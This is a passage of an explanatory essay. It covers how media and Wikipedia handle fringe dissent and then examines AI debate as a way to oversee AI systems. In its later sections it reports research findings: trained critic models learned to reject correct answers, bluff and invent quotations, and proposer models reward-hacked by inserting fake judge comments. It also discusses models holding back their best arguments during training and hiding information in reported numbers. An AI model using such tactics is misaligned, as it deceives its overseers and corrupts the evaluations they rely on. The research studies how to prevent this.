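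That September Fran Unsworth, the BBC's head of news, sent journalists a briefing which admitted that the corporation got climate change wrong "too often". It said impartiality did not require including people who deny climate change outright, just as nobody would invite a guest to deny last Saturday's football score after "the referee has spoken". Sceptics could still appear, for instance to argue about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, but interviewers should be ready to challenge them.

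The football comparison is a bit too simple, because a scientific consensus isn't final in the way a referee's decision is. But the briefing sensibly treated a question with overwhelming evidence as settled and left open several that were less certain.

### Wikipedia's rule of weight

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, often anonymous, and many have no expertise in what they write about. The site's neutrality policy requires them to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A significant minority view gets some space, and a view held by a tiny minority may get none except in an article about that view.

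An editor who follows this rule does not have to decide who is right. The number of objections someone posts on an article's discussion page doesn't matter either, since an objection gains no weight until reliable sources take it up. Editors then argue about which sources are reliable, sometimes just as bitterly, but once they have agreed that a journal is unreliable, they can apply that decision to hundreds of articles.

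In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson followed 63 English Wikipedia articles on pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and similar subjects through their successive versions. He graded how each version treated the fringe view, from presenting it as normal to actively debunking it. The articles became much less friendly to fringe views over the years. Steinsson attributes this to a change in how editors read an ambiguous neutrality policy. Early on, many took neutrality to mean describing both sides without judging them, but editors later took it to mean stating plainly what the best sources say.

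He argues that the change happened because editors who lost the early disputes gave up and left, or were banned. Those who stayed agreed with the new reading, so they won the next disputes more easily. He supports this by tracing particular disputes and what happened to the people in them, which is better evidence than the trend in the articles alone.

The same process ran in the other direction on Croatian Wikipedia, which also had a neutrality policy. For about a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the site and drove out editors who objected, and its articles played down the crimes of the country's wartime fascist regime. The effect of a weight rule therefore depends heavily on who applies it. We also can't tell from Steinsson's sample how often the stricter reading worked against a correct minority view, because he chose subjects on which the minority is nearly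 always wrong.

### Experiments on readers

The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested how false balance affects an audience. He showed people a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling which issues had a strong consensus. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

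This result is discouraging for editors, because everyone had the exact count in front of them. It suggests that if a presenter says before a debate that nearly all scientists take one side, this will not fully undo the debate's effect.

Warning readers beforehand may work better. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports two experiments. In one, with 714 Americans, a news article that set a contrarian against mainstream climate scientists lowered readers' estimates of how many scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Explaining beforehand how such articles mislead removed this effect. The other experiment, with 392 people, used a petition rejecting human-caused warming, signed by thousands of people, most of whom had no expertise in climate. The warning worked even though it didn't mention the petition and instead described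 an old cigarette advertisement that had used doctors in a similar way.

If that result is general, defenders could explain a trick once instead of answering it on every subject. Later evidence is mixed. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of advance message on 6,816 people in 12 countries, then showed them real climate disinformation. The disinformation did damage, and the messages gave almost no protection. The study did not directly replicate the earlier work, because most of the messages tried to build up something general, such as trust in scientists, rather than explain a particular trick. But it suggests that a vague warning is not enough.

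Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested ways to respond after someone has argued against the science. In six experiments, mostly about vaccination, 1,773 participants followed a discussion in which a defender corrected the facts, exposed the attacker's technique, did both, or gave no answer. For example, the defender exposed a demand for impossible proof by pointing out that no medical product is 100 per cent safe. Giving no answer had the worst effect on participants' attitudes. Correcting the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage, but Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that doing both was better than doing one.

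They also found no sign that answering made matters worse, even among groups likely to resist. But answering only reduced the damage, which supports editors who decline to host the discussion. If the discussion is happening anyway, a defender should take part, and can prepare by learning a handful of techniques if learning every fact about vaccines would take too long.

Exposing misleading techniques could also make people more suspicious of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of online games that teach players to spot misinformation. Players rated more false headlines as false, but also more true ones, so they had not become better at telling the two apart. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) then pooled 33 experiments on warnings and games, with about 37,000 participants, and found that people got better at telling true headlines from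 false ones without becoming more suspicious overall. Their sample is much larger, though some of the researchers had helped develop the method they were evaluating. Judging headlines is also an easy test, since a misleading argument about a study is usually harder to spot than a false headline.

### Could these rules silence dissenters who are right?

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to attempts to single out bad dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they accept that companies have manufactured doubt and that it has done harm, but they argue that nobody can reliably identify the harmful kind. Motives are hard to see, a person with bad motives can still be right, and scientists disagree about which standards research has to meet. A rule against bad dissent will therefore catch some good dissent, and researchers who fear being called deniers may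 keep quiet about awkward results. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that many policy fights are really about values or distrust of institutions, and that suppressing dissenters is likely to deepen the distrust.

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its advisers thought the disease spread mainly through large droplets that soon fall to the ground, and through contaminated surfaces. Within days, Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, and others told the WHO that people were probably also catching it from much smaller particles that float around a room. In July she and Donald Milton published an appeal that 239 scientists supported. They could point to cases such as a choir rehearsal in Washington state, after which 53 of the 61 people present fell ill. The WHO conceded the point slowly, and first used the word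 "airborne" for ordinary spread of the disease on its website in December 2021.

In April 2020, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that videos contradicting the WHO's recommendations would break the site's rules. That rule would have allowed the company to remove videos about floating particles, whether or not it ever did.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) proposed that dissent does science more harm than good when four conditions all hold. The table applies these conditions to this case and to the cigarette companies.

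| Condition | Cigarette companies on lung cancer | Scientists on airborne COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences | Yes, more people would die from smoking | Less clearly. The main cost would be needless ventilation and masks, though hospitals were short of masks |
| The dissenting research breaks established standards | Yes, the companies suppressed unwelcome results | No, they used ordinary methods from the study of airborne particles |
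| The dissenters avoid risks to producers at the expense of the public | Yes | No |
| The two kinds of risk fall on different people | Yes | Hardly applies |

The conditions sort these two cases correctly without anyone having to guess at motives, but they work less well elsewhere. A WHO adviser in March 2020 might have said that the physicists broke the standards, because his field wanted studies of patients and they had brought models of air flow. Opponents of vaccines don't meet the third condition, since they exaggerate a risk to the public and care little about the manufacturers. Biddle and Leuschner offered the conditions as enough to show that dissent is harmful. Dissent that fails to meet them could still be harmful, and a judge who relied on them would miss a lot of it.

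De Melo-Martín and Intemann are probably right that no test will be free of mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends on what happens to the dissenters it misjudges. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 objections, of which 50 are sound, and has a test that flags 90 per cent of the spurious ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 855 spurious objections and five sound ones. About a third of the remaining 140 are sound, up from one in 20. If the regulator discards the flagged objections, it loses five sound ones, and one of those might be about the air in hospitals. If it instead sends them back and asks for a specific reason that someone can check, a dissenter like Morawska could answer promptly, while most of the people who sent the 855 spurious objections would probably give up.

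By this measure, YouTube's rule was the worst, because it treated one organisation's current advice as the test of truth and removed whatever disagreed with it. Under the BBC's guidance, a dissenter loses some airtime but can still publish elsewhere. Wikipedia's rule makes a correct minority wait until reliable sources take up its evidence, which would have kept Marshall and Warren's bacteria on the margins of its article on ulcers for several years. That delay is acceptable in an encyclopaedia, but the WHO was deciding what hospitals should do that month, so it needed someone to examine the physicists' evidence while they were still in the minority.

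## AI debate in theory: can an attacker defeat a true claim?

The WHO could have found experts to check the physicists' evidence, but companies that train AI models may have to judge work that no human can check unaided, such as a long research project by a model that knows more than its supervisors. If they reward whatever looks good to a human, they may train the model to make convincing mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a second model look for the mistakes and a human judge the argument between the two models.

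### The debate game

Two models see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training reinforces whatever won. Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob and write about them as if they were people, and some experiments do use human debaters.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters tell a judge where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, without either of them listing every good and bad thing about Alaska and Bali. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!",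 she would have lost for abandoning her own answer.

The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth should be a model's best way to win, because any lie gives its opponent a chance to refute it. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test in each setting.

Their proof concerns an idealised game in which the debaters can compute anything and the judge is a fast, reliable algorithm. Such a judge can check a solution it is given without any debate. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class than the problems whose solutions it can check alone. PSPACE includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after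 another champion has played as well as possible against it.

### Why Brandolini's law can also be true

This premise is compatible with Brandolini's law because the two assume different judging rules. Brandolini was thinking of public argument, where a liar can make any number of points and drop each one as soon as somebody answers it. In the debate game, both sides get the same number of turns, a debater who changes the subject loses, and refuting a lie only requires showing one flaw to one attentive judge.

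Each debater also has to give an answer, which makes it harder to attack a claim without defending anything. But the rules allow "nobody knows" as an answer, and the cigarette companies would presumably have given that answer.

### How recursion helps the defender

Suppose Alice defends a true claim that rests on ten subclaims, each of which rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. In a public argument, an attacker can question all 1,000 claims at the bottom level. If Alice needed an hour to defend each one, she would need 1,000 hours.

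In a recursive debate, Bob disputes one of the ten subclaims, then one of the ten beneath it, then one of the ten beneath that. Alice answers three times. The judge examines a single end point, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. If everything Alice said is true, Bob loses whichever path he takes, even though his objections take little effort to make.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a false claim fails. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. The judge can't count them all but can check a single number. Alice has to say how many of her 26 are below 50 and how many are not. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be false. Perhaps she claims 11 in the upper half. Bob disputes that half, and she has to divide it again. After at most seven divisions she is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91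 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. Doubling the range adds only one division, so the method also works for counts far too large for anyone to check in full.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to look up only about 20, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one location in a million. However, the paper assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a faulty step if there is one.

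### What recursion requires

Recursion protects a true claim only if Bob has to commit to a specific flaw. If he can try another path whenever he loses one, Alice may have to defend all 1,000 end points.

The judge also has to be right about whichever end point Bob steers the debate to. A judge who is 99 per cent accurate would get ten of the 1,000 end points wrong. Bob would defeat Alice's true claim once in 100 debates if he picked paths at random, but if he knew the judge's weaknesses, he could steer towards one of those ten and win every time.

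### Rules against evasion, ambiguity and misleading framing

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. The first debates were free exchanges of text, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

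Dishonest debaters often got away with evading questions. When one honest debater asked about ice of uneven density, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question to gain control of the discussion. The team responded by making the debate explicitly recursive. Each debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round is about one disputed objection. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

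This made ambiguity more useful to a liar. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, and they could later claim that a vague sentence had meant whatever suited them. For example, "the bubble makes the ice lighter" is true if it compares the cube with a solid one of the same size, but false if it means that the same ice would weigh more without the bubble.

The remedy was a form of cross-examination in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the model from the moment it made the statement. A witness in court can often see where the questions are leading, but the copy predates the dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning would help its side. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge the most revealing answer. A liar therefore has to either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a definite claim to attack, or risk contradicting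 itself. This goes further than Hamblin's public record of commitments because it holds speakers to a meaning as well as to their words. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

True statements can also mislead, as the DrinkWise posters did. Some dishonest debaters broke a puzzle down in an unhelpful way and made only true claims about the pieces, which left the honest debater with no false claim to dispute. Barnes and colleagues required both sides to present their own case, so that neither could spend the whole debate attacking. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later addition that let debaters argue about which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round.

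They also changed the scoring so that an honest debater could admit some doubt. Suppose a subclaim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. A logarithmic score instead depends on the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

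Under another rule, debaters lost a small part of their score for choosing what to discuss next. This stopped them from endlessly returning to the same question.

### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules helps when the honest debater can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that contains one error. Bob knows the claim is false because he has a good argument against it, but each of Alice's steps looks plausible to him. If he picks one at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. Alice's argument is called an obfuscated argument, and an attacker could defeat a true claim by constructing one for the opposite claim.

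Obfuscated arguments can take little effort to make because Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either. In an example from logic, Barnes and Christiano suppose that she wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, which is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, and after seven rounds there would be 128 statements, one of them false. Since the debate follows a single path, she has to write only two new statements in each round.

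A more concrete example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A debater who says it is prime could claim that it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false could use that ability to find the factors.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. They were more worried about the physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, they could make an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had been studying, and the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps.

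### The mirror problem

An honest Bob can say only that some step in Alice's flawed argument must be wrong, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument.

| Alice's argument | Bob | If the judge believes Bob | If the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Dishonest | Rejects a true claim | Accepts a true claim |
| One hidden error | Honest | Rejects a false claim | Accepts a false claim |

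A judge will reject true claims by always believing Bob and accept false ones by never believing him. Checking a few steps barely helps. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the judge checks ten steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 to 53 per cent. It reaches 67 per cent after 50 steps and 91 per cent after 90, but by then the judge has done nearly all the work that debate was meant to save.

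"There's a mistake in there somewhere" may be the easiest objection to make. It takes one sentence and fits any argument, but answering it fully requires checking every step. A judge could require critics to name a specific flaw, which would stop the dishonest Bob but would also let Alice's obfuscated argument succeed.

It would help to know whether Bob could find an error if there were one. If a good mathematician searches a ten-line proof and finds nothing wrong, the proof is probably sound. But Bob's confidence may come from solving hundreds of similar problems, and he can't turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent sure of many more things than they could demonstrate to a layperson step by step.

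### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which Bob can win without finding the error:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

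Alice scores by predicting Bob's mistakes. In each round, the judge compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its subclaims imply. In the last round, the judge compares it with the human's verdict instead. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she predicted and loses them if he was wrong in the other. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can recover her early losses once Bob, or the human, tells the truth.

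In the 100-step argument with one hidden error, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, so each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. Alice picks a step and says that his figure is too low. If the size of the error in Bob's estimate determines the reward, she gains 0.01 points in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right, and loses 0.99 points in the one case where it is wrong. Her average gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore zero.

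Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice gains 0.01 for certain, compared with zero for the liar, so her honest argument has almost no advantage over an obfuscated one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by requiring the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To deny this, Bob must maintain that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong, so the probability he gives each of being wrong must average at least 25 per cent. Alice can pick a study that he doubts by at least that much and gain 0.25 points or more.

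Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument can secure a minimum average score whatever Bob does. They also proved that for any prover who always lies, there is a Bob who can keep her average score close to zero, even if her arguments are obfuscated. But Bob may have to work much harder than Alice. Their limit on his work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice would have to spread her 100 steps over several rounds. The 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability wrongly.

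### Does it solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was telling such arguments apart from honest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, because it showed that obfuscation threatens only the honest prover's ability to win. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and said he hoped for more experiments with people.

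Barnes seems to be right. The protocol doesn't distinguish the two cases in the mirror problem. It discourages a prover from using an obfuscated argument for a false claim, but in doing so it rejects a true claim when every available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge this when they describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, and they leave open whether most questions have stable arguments.

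Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. He also accepted that systematic human bias, such as optimism about new safety schemes, could break the method.

### A limit for fragile arguments

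*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either pick a subclaim for the next round or win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim. If a majority don't, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking a wrong one at random. With three levels of argument like this, each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 attempts would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching one. If there were 99 papers at each level, checking every end point would take about 970,000 checks. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99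 papers support her, one wrong paper would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

Bob therefore doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average. An honest Alice wins every time if her argument is stable, but she loses if she can cite only 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 are right.

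Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about the steps only by asking the judge. Arguments in which every step must hold are the hardest case, because finding one error takes about as much work as checking every step. This supports Barnes's view, though Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what Bob himself knows.

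Their measure also helps explain why a judge should assess the evidence as a whole. Suppose five independent studies support a claim and any three would be enough to establish it. A critic who rejects the claim must argue that at least three are wrong. If the critic is right, checking one study at random would reveal an error at least 60 per cent of the time. If the judge instead insists that all five must hold, one bad study defeats the claim, and a random check may have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. But even when three studies are enough, the claim still depends on the assumption that the five share no flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could accurately tell if pieces of evidence are independent.

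### Winning with true statements

An attacker may be able to defeat a true claim without saying anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which each statement reveals one true fact. The judge hears only a limited number of facts and, like the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, never asks why a debater chose them. The truth wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on. If the debate is even one turn too short, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

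Some questions are unfair to one side. If a claim is true only when ten facts all hold, its defender has to reveal all ten, while the attacker can avoid mentioning them. In other debates, every new fact changes the judge's mind, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey also describe distracting evidence, which again makes a true claim harder to defend than to attack. The attacker reveals one fact that seems to refute the claim, and the defender needs several turns to explain why it doesn't. For example, an attacker could dispute that carbon dioxide warms the Earth by pointing out that Mars is freezing despite all its carbon dioxide.

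The truth is more likely to win when each fact is independent evidence, because both debaters then do best by presenting their strongest facts, and it doesn't matter who goes first. But a short debate can still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the defender has ten facts that each double the odds of the claim, and the attacker has three that each divide them by three. If the judge starts at even odds and hears three facts from each side, the odds fall to 8 to 27, a probability of 23 per cent. If the defender can present all ten, the odds are 1,024 to 27, or 97 per cent. A limit on the number of points can therefore hurt a defender with many modest facts as well as a critic with many modest objections.

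Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the result depends on who speaks first. If reversing the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that is too far off. Small deviations don't change who wins, so a debater can shade the numbers to convey information about an unrelated question. This information adds up over many rounds. Checking for persistent deviations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A debater using ordinary language has much more freedom. For example, a model could correctly argue that one drug is safe while choosing evidence that makes a rival drug look dangerous.

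### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an AI company would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. The company would have to show that the model has learned to play the debate game about as well as it can, that good play makes it honest nearly all the time, that continued training keeps it honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate an occasional mistake.

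They didn't think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. Besides obfuscated arguments and unreliable human judges, they worried that a model might deliberately avoid its best counterarguments during training, so that training would never reinforce them. The proofs describe what the best players would do, so they don't cover a model that holds back.

Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer when a question has no stable argument. A research assistant can then look for another argument or work on something else. But if a regulator must prove harm and gets no answer, the product stays on sale.

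## AI debate in experiments: what critics learn to do

In an experiment, unlike in a proof, the critic learns whatever wins against the judge it faces. Researchers have seen critics learn to attack correct answers.

Early studies mostly tested whether debate helps the judge, without training the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than the single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but a team led by Zachary Kenton got mixed results when the judge could see everything the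 debaters saw.

Some later teams trained the debaters, and others tested much stronger ones. The critics' behavior depended heavily on the rules, including what earned them a reward.

### Rewarding the critic only for rejection

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a weaker model acted as judge, accepting or rejecting the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the attack and the critic then spoke again. The proposer was rewarded when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

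In the longer version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, often for not being fully proved, even though the problems asked only for an answer. It also learned to approve a solution in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same decline, but it was slower and smaller.

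Even so, the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising. It could learn from a judge that rejected most correct solutions because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above average. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of the right ones and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Right attempts then score 0.10 on average and wrong ones 0.02, against an overall average of 0.06, so training still favours the right ones. A good judge that accepted 90 per cent of right attempts and 10 per cent of wrong ones would make the difference ten times as large, but in the same direction. The proposer would learn nothing useful only if the judge rejected right and wrong attempts equally often.

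The harm the critic does therefore depends on how people use the judge's verdicts. A developer who only wants a better proposer can discard the verdicts after training, but a regulator who relied on this judge to decide which claims are true would reject a great many true ones.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic was rewarded only for rejection, not for honesty, and it had the last word. They suggest penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify an objection as spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. The penalty would discourage spurious objections, a little like an order to pay the other side's legal costs. But someone would still have to recognise which objections are spurious, and this judge was bad at that. Wells and colleagues had not yet tested either remedy, and they worried that preventing one trick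 might only expose a subtler one.

### Word limits

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with more capable models and harder problems, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, and RLAIF is training in which an AI model gives the score. A Gemini model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker Gemini model judged. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the two sides split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

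Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. It began inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's scores kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell.

Adding a critic prevented this decline, but only once the critic had a word limit. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The team later tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over.

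| What the proposer trained against | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also heard a critic with a word limit | 74.7% |
| True answers, with no judge | 77.3% |

The critic therefore added 2.1 of the 4.7 points that true answers would have added, or 45 per cent. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak, when accuracy held steady with a critic and fell without one. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is very useful. The 2.1-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because the figures pool four runs with a critic and three without, and the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

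The word limit applied to the critic but not to the proposer's solution. This reverses the usual asymmetry between attack and defense, because the defender can use as much space as the answer needs while the attacker has to choose its best point. Like a limit on the number of objections, the word limit can also hurt an attacker who is right. Explaining why one step of a long calculation fails could easily take more than 100 words, and a weak judge may not follow a compressed version. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and hope to find less restrictive rules.

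The limits didn't make the critic honest, either. Some of its attacks pointed to steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

### Should a developer tolerate a dishonest critic?

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whatever its instructions, because it still got more reward when the solution was rejected. The proposer also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

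Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not regard a lying critic as a failure of the method. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's honesty matters little because the developer will keep only the proposer's first answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that rewarding a wrong answer in training is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

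This is a reasonable defence as long as the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones under attack. The collapse without word limits shows that the judge can lose that ability. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also admit that their critics fell short of a good lawyer and often tried to impress the judge in silly, superficial ways. They think the critic has a built-in advantage, since it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write one that survives any attack.

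One alternative is to reward the critic whenever the judge correctly accepts or rejects the solution. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when its own assessment counted, so it had the ability but struggled to persuade the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. This reward also requires a known answer, which rules it out for most of the questions that debate is meant to settle.

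### The right to reply

Letting the proposer reply helped most when the judge was weak, and brought no advantage with a better judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then relied on bluffing, either inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the better judge and no reply.

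A proposer can easily expose an invented quotation, which may be why the reply helped, but the reply also gave the proposer the last word. In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the proposer could also reply, but the critic spoke last and the weak judge failed badly. Neither team changed only the order of speaking, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from answering the critic and how much from speaking last. The proposer had also picked up some of the critic's crude tactics, so its replies were not especially good arguments.

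Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied these rules without training any models. They had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side could make several attempts and use the one that did best with the judge. This imitates some of the effect of training. It cost about $500 a question when they also generated replies.

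Adding a critic generally made solutions more accurate. Using the critic's most effective attack instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think helped more than debate.

If these results hold up, a developer could use an ordinary, untrained critic and never teach a model to attack correct answers. But in Kenton and colleagues' early trials, critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. The results may differ because one setup involves training and the other selection. Over a long training run, a proposer can discover what a fixed critic always misses, but choosing among 50 solutions can't produce a trick that none of them contains. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covers only 28 questions, too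 few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

### Critics free to agree

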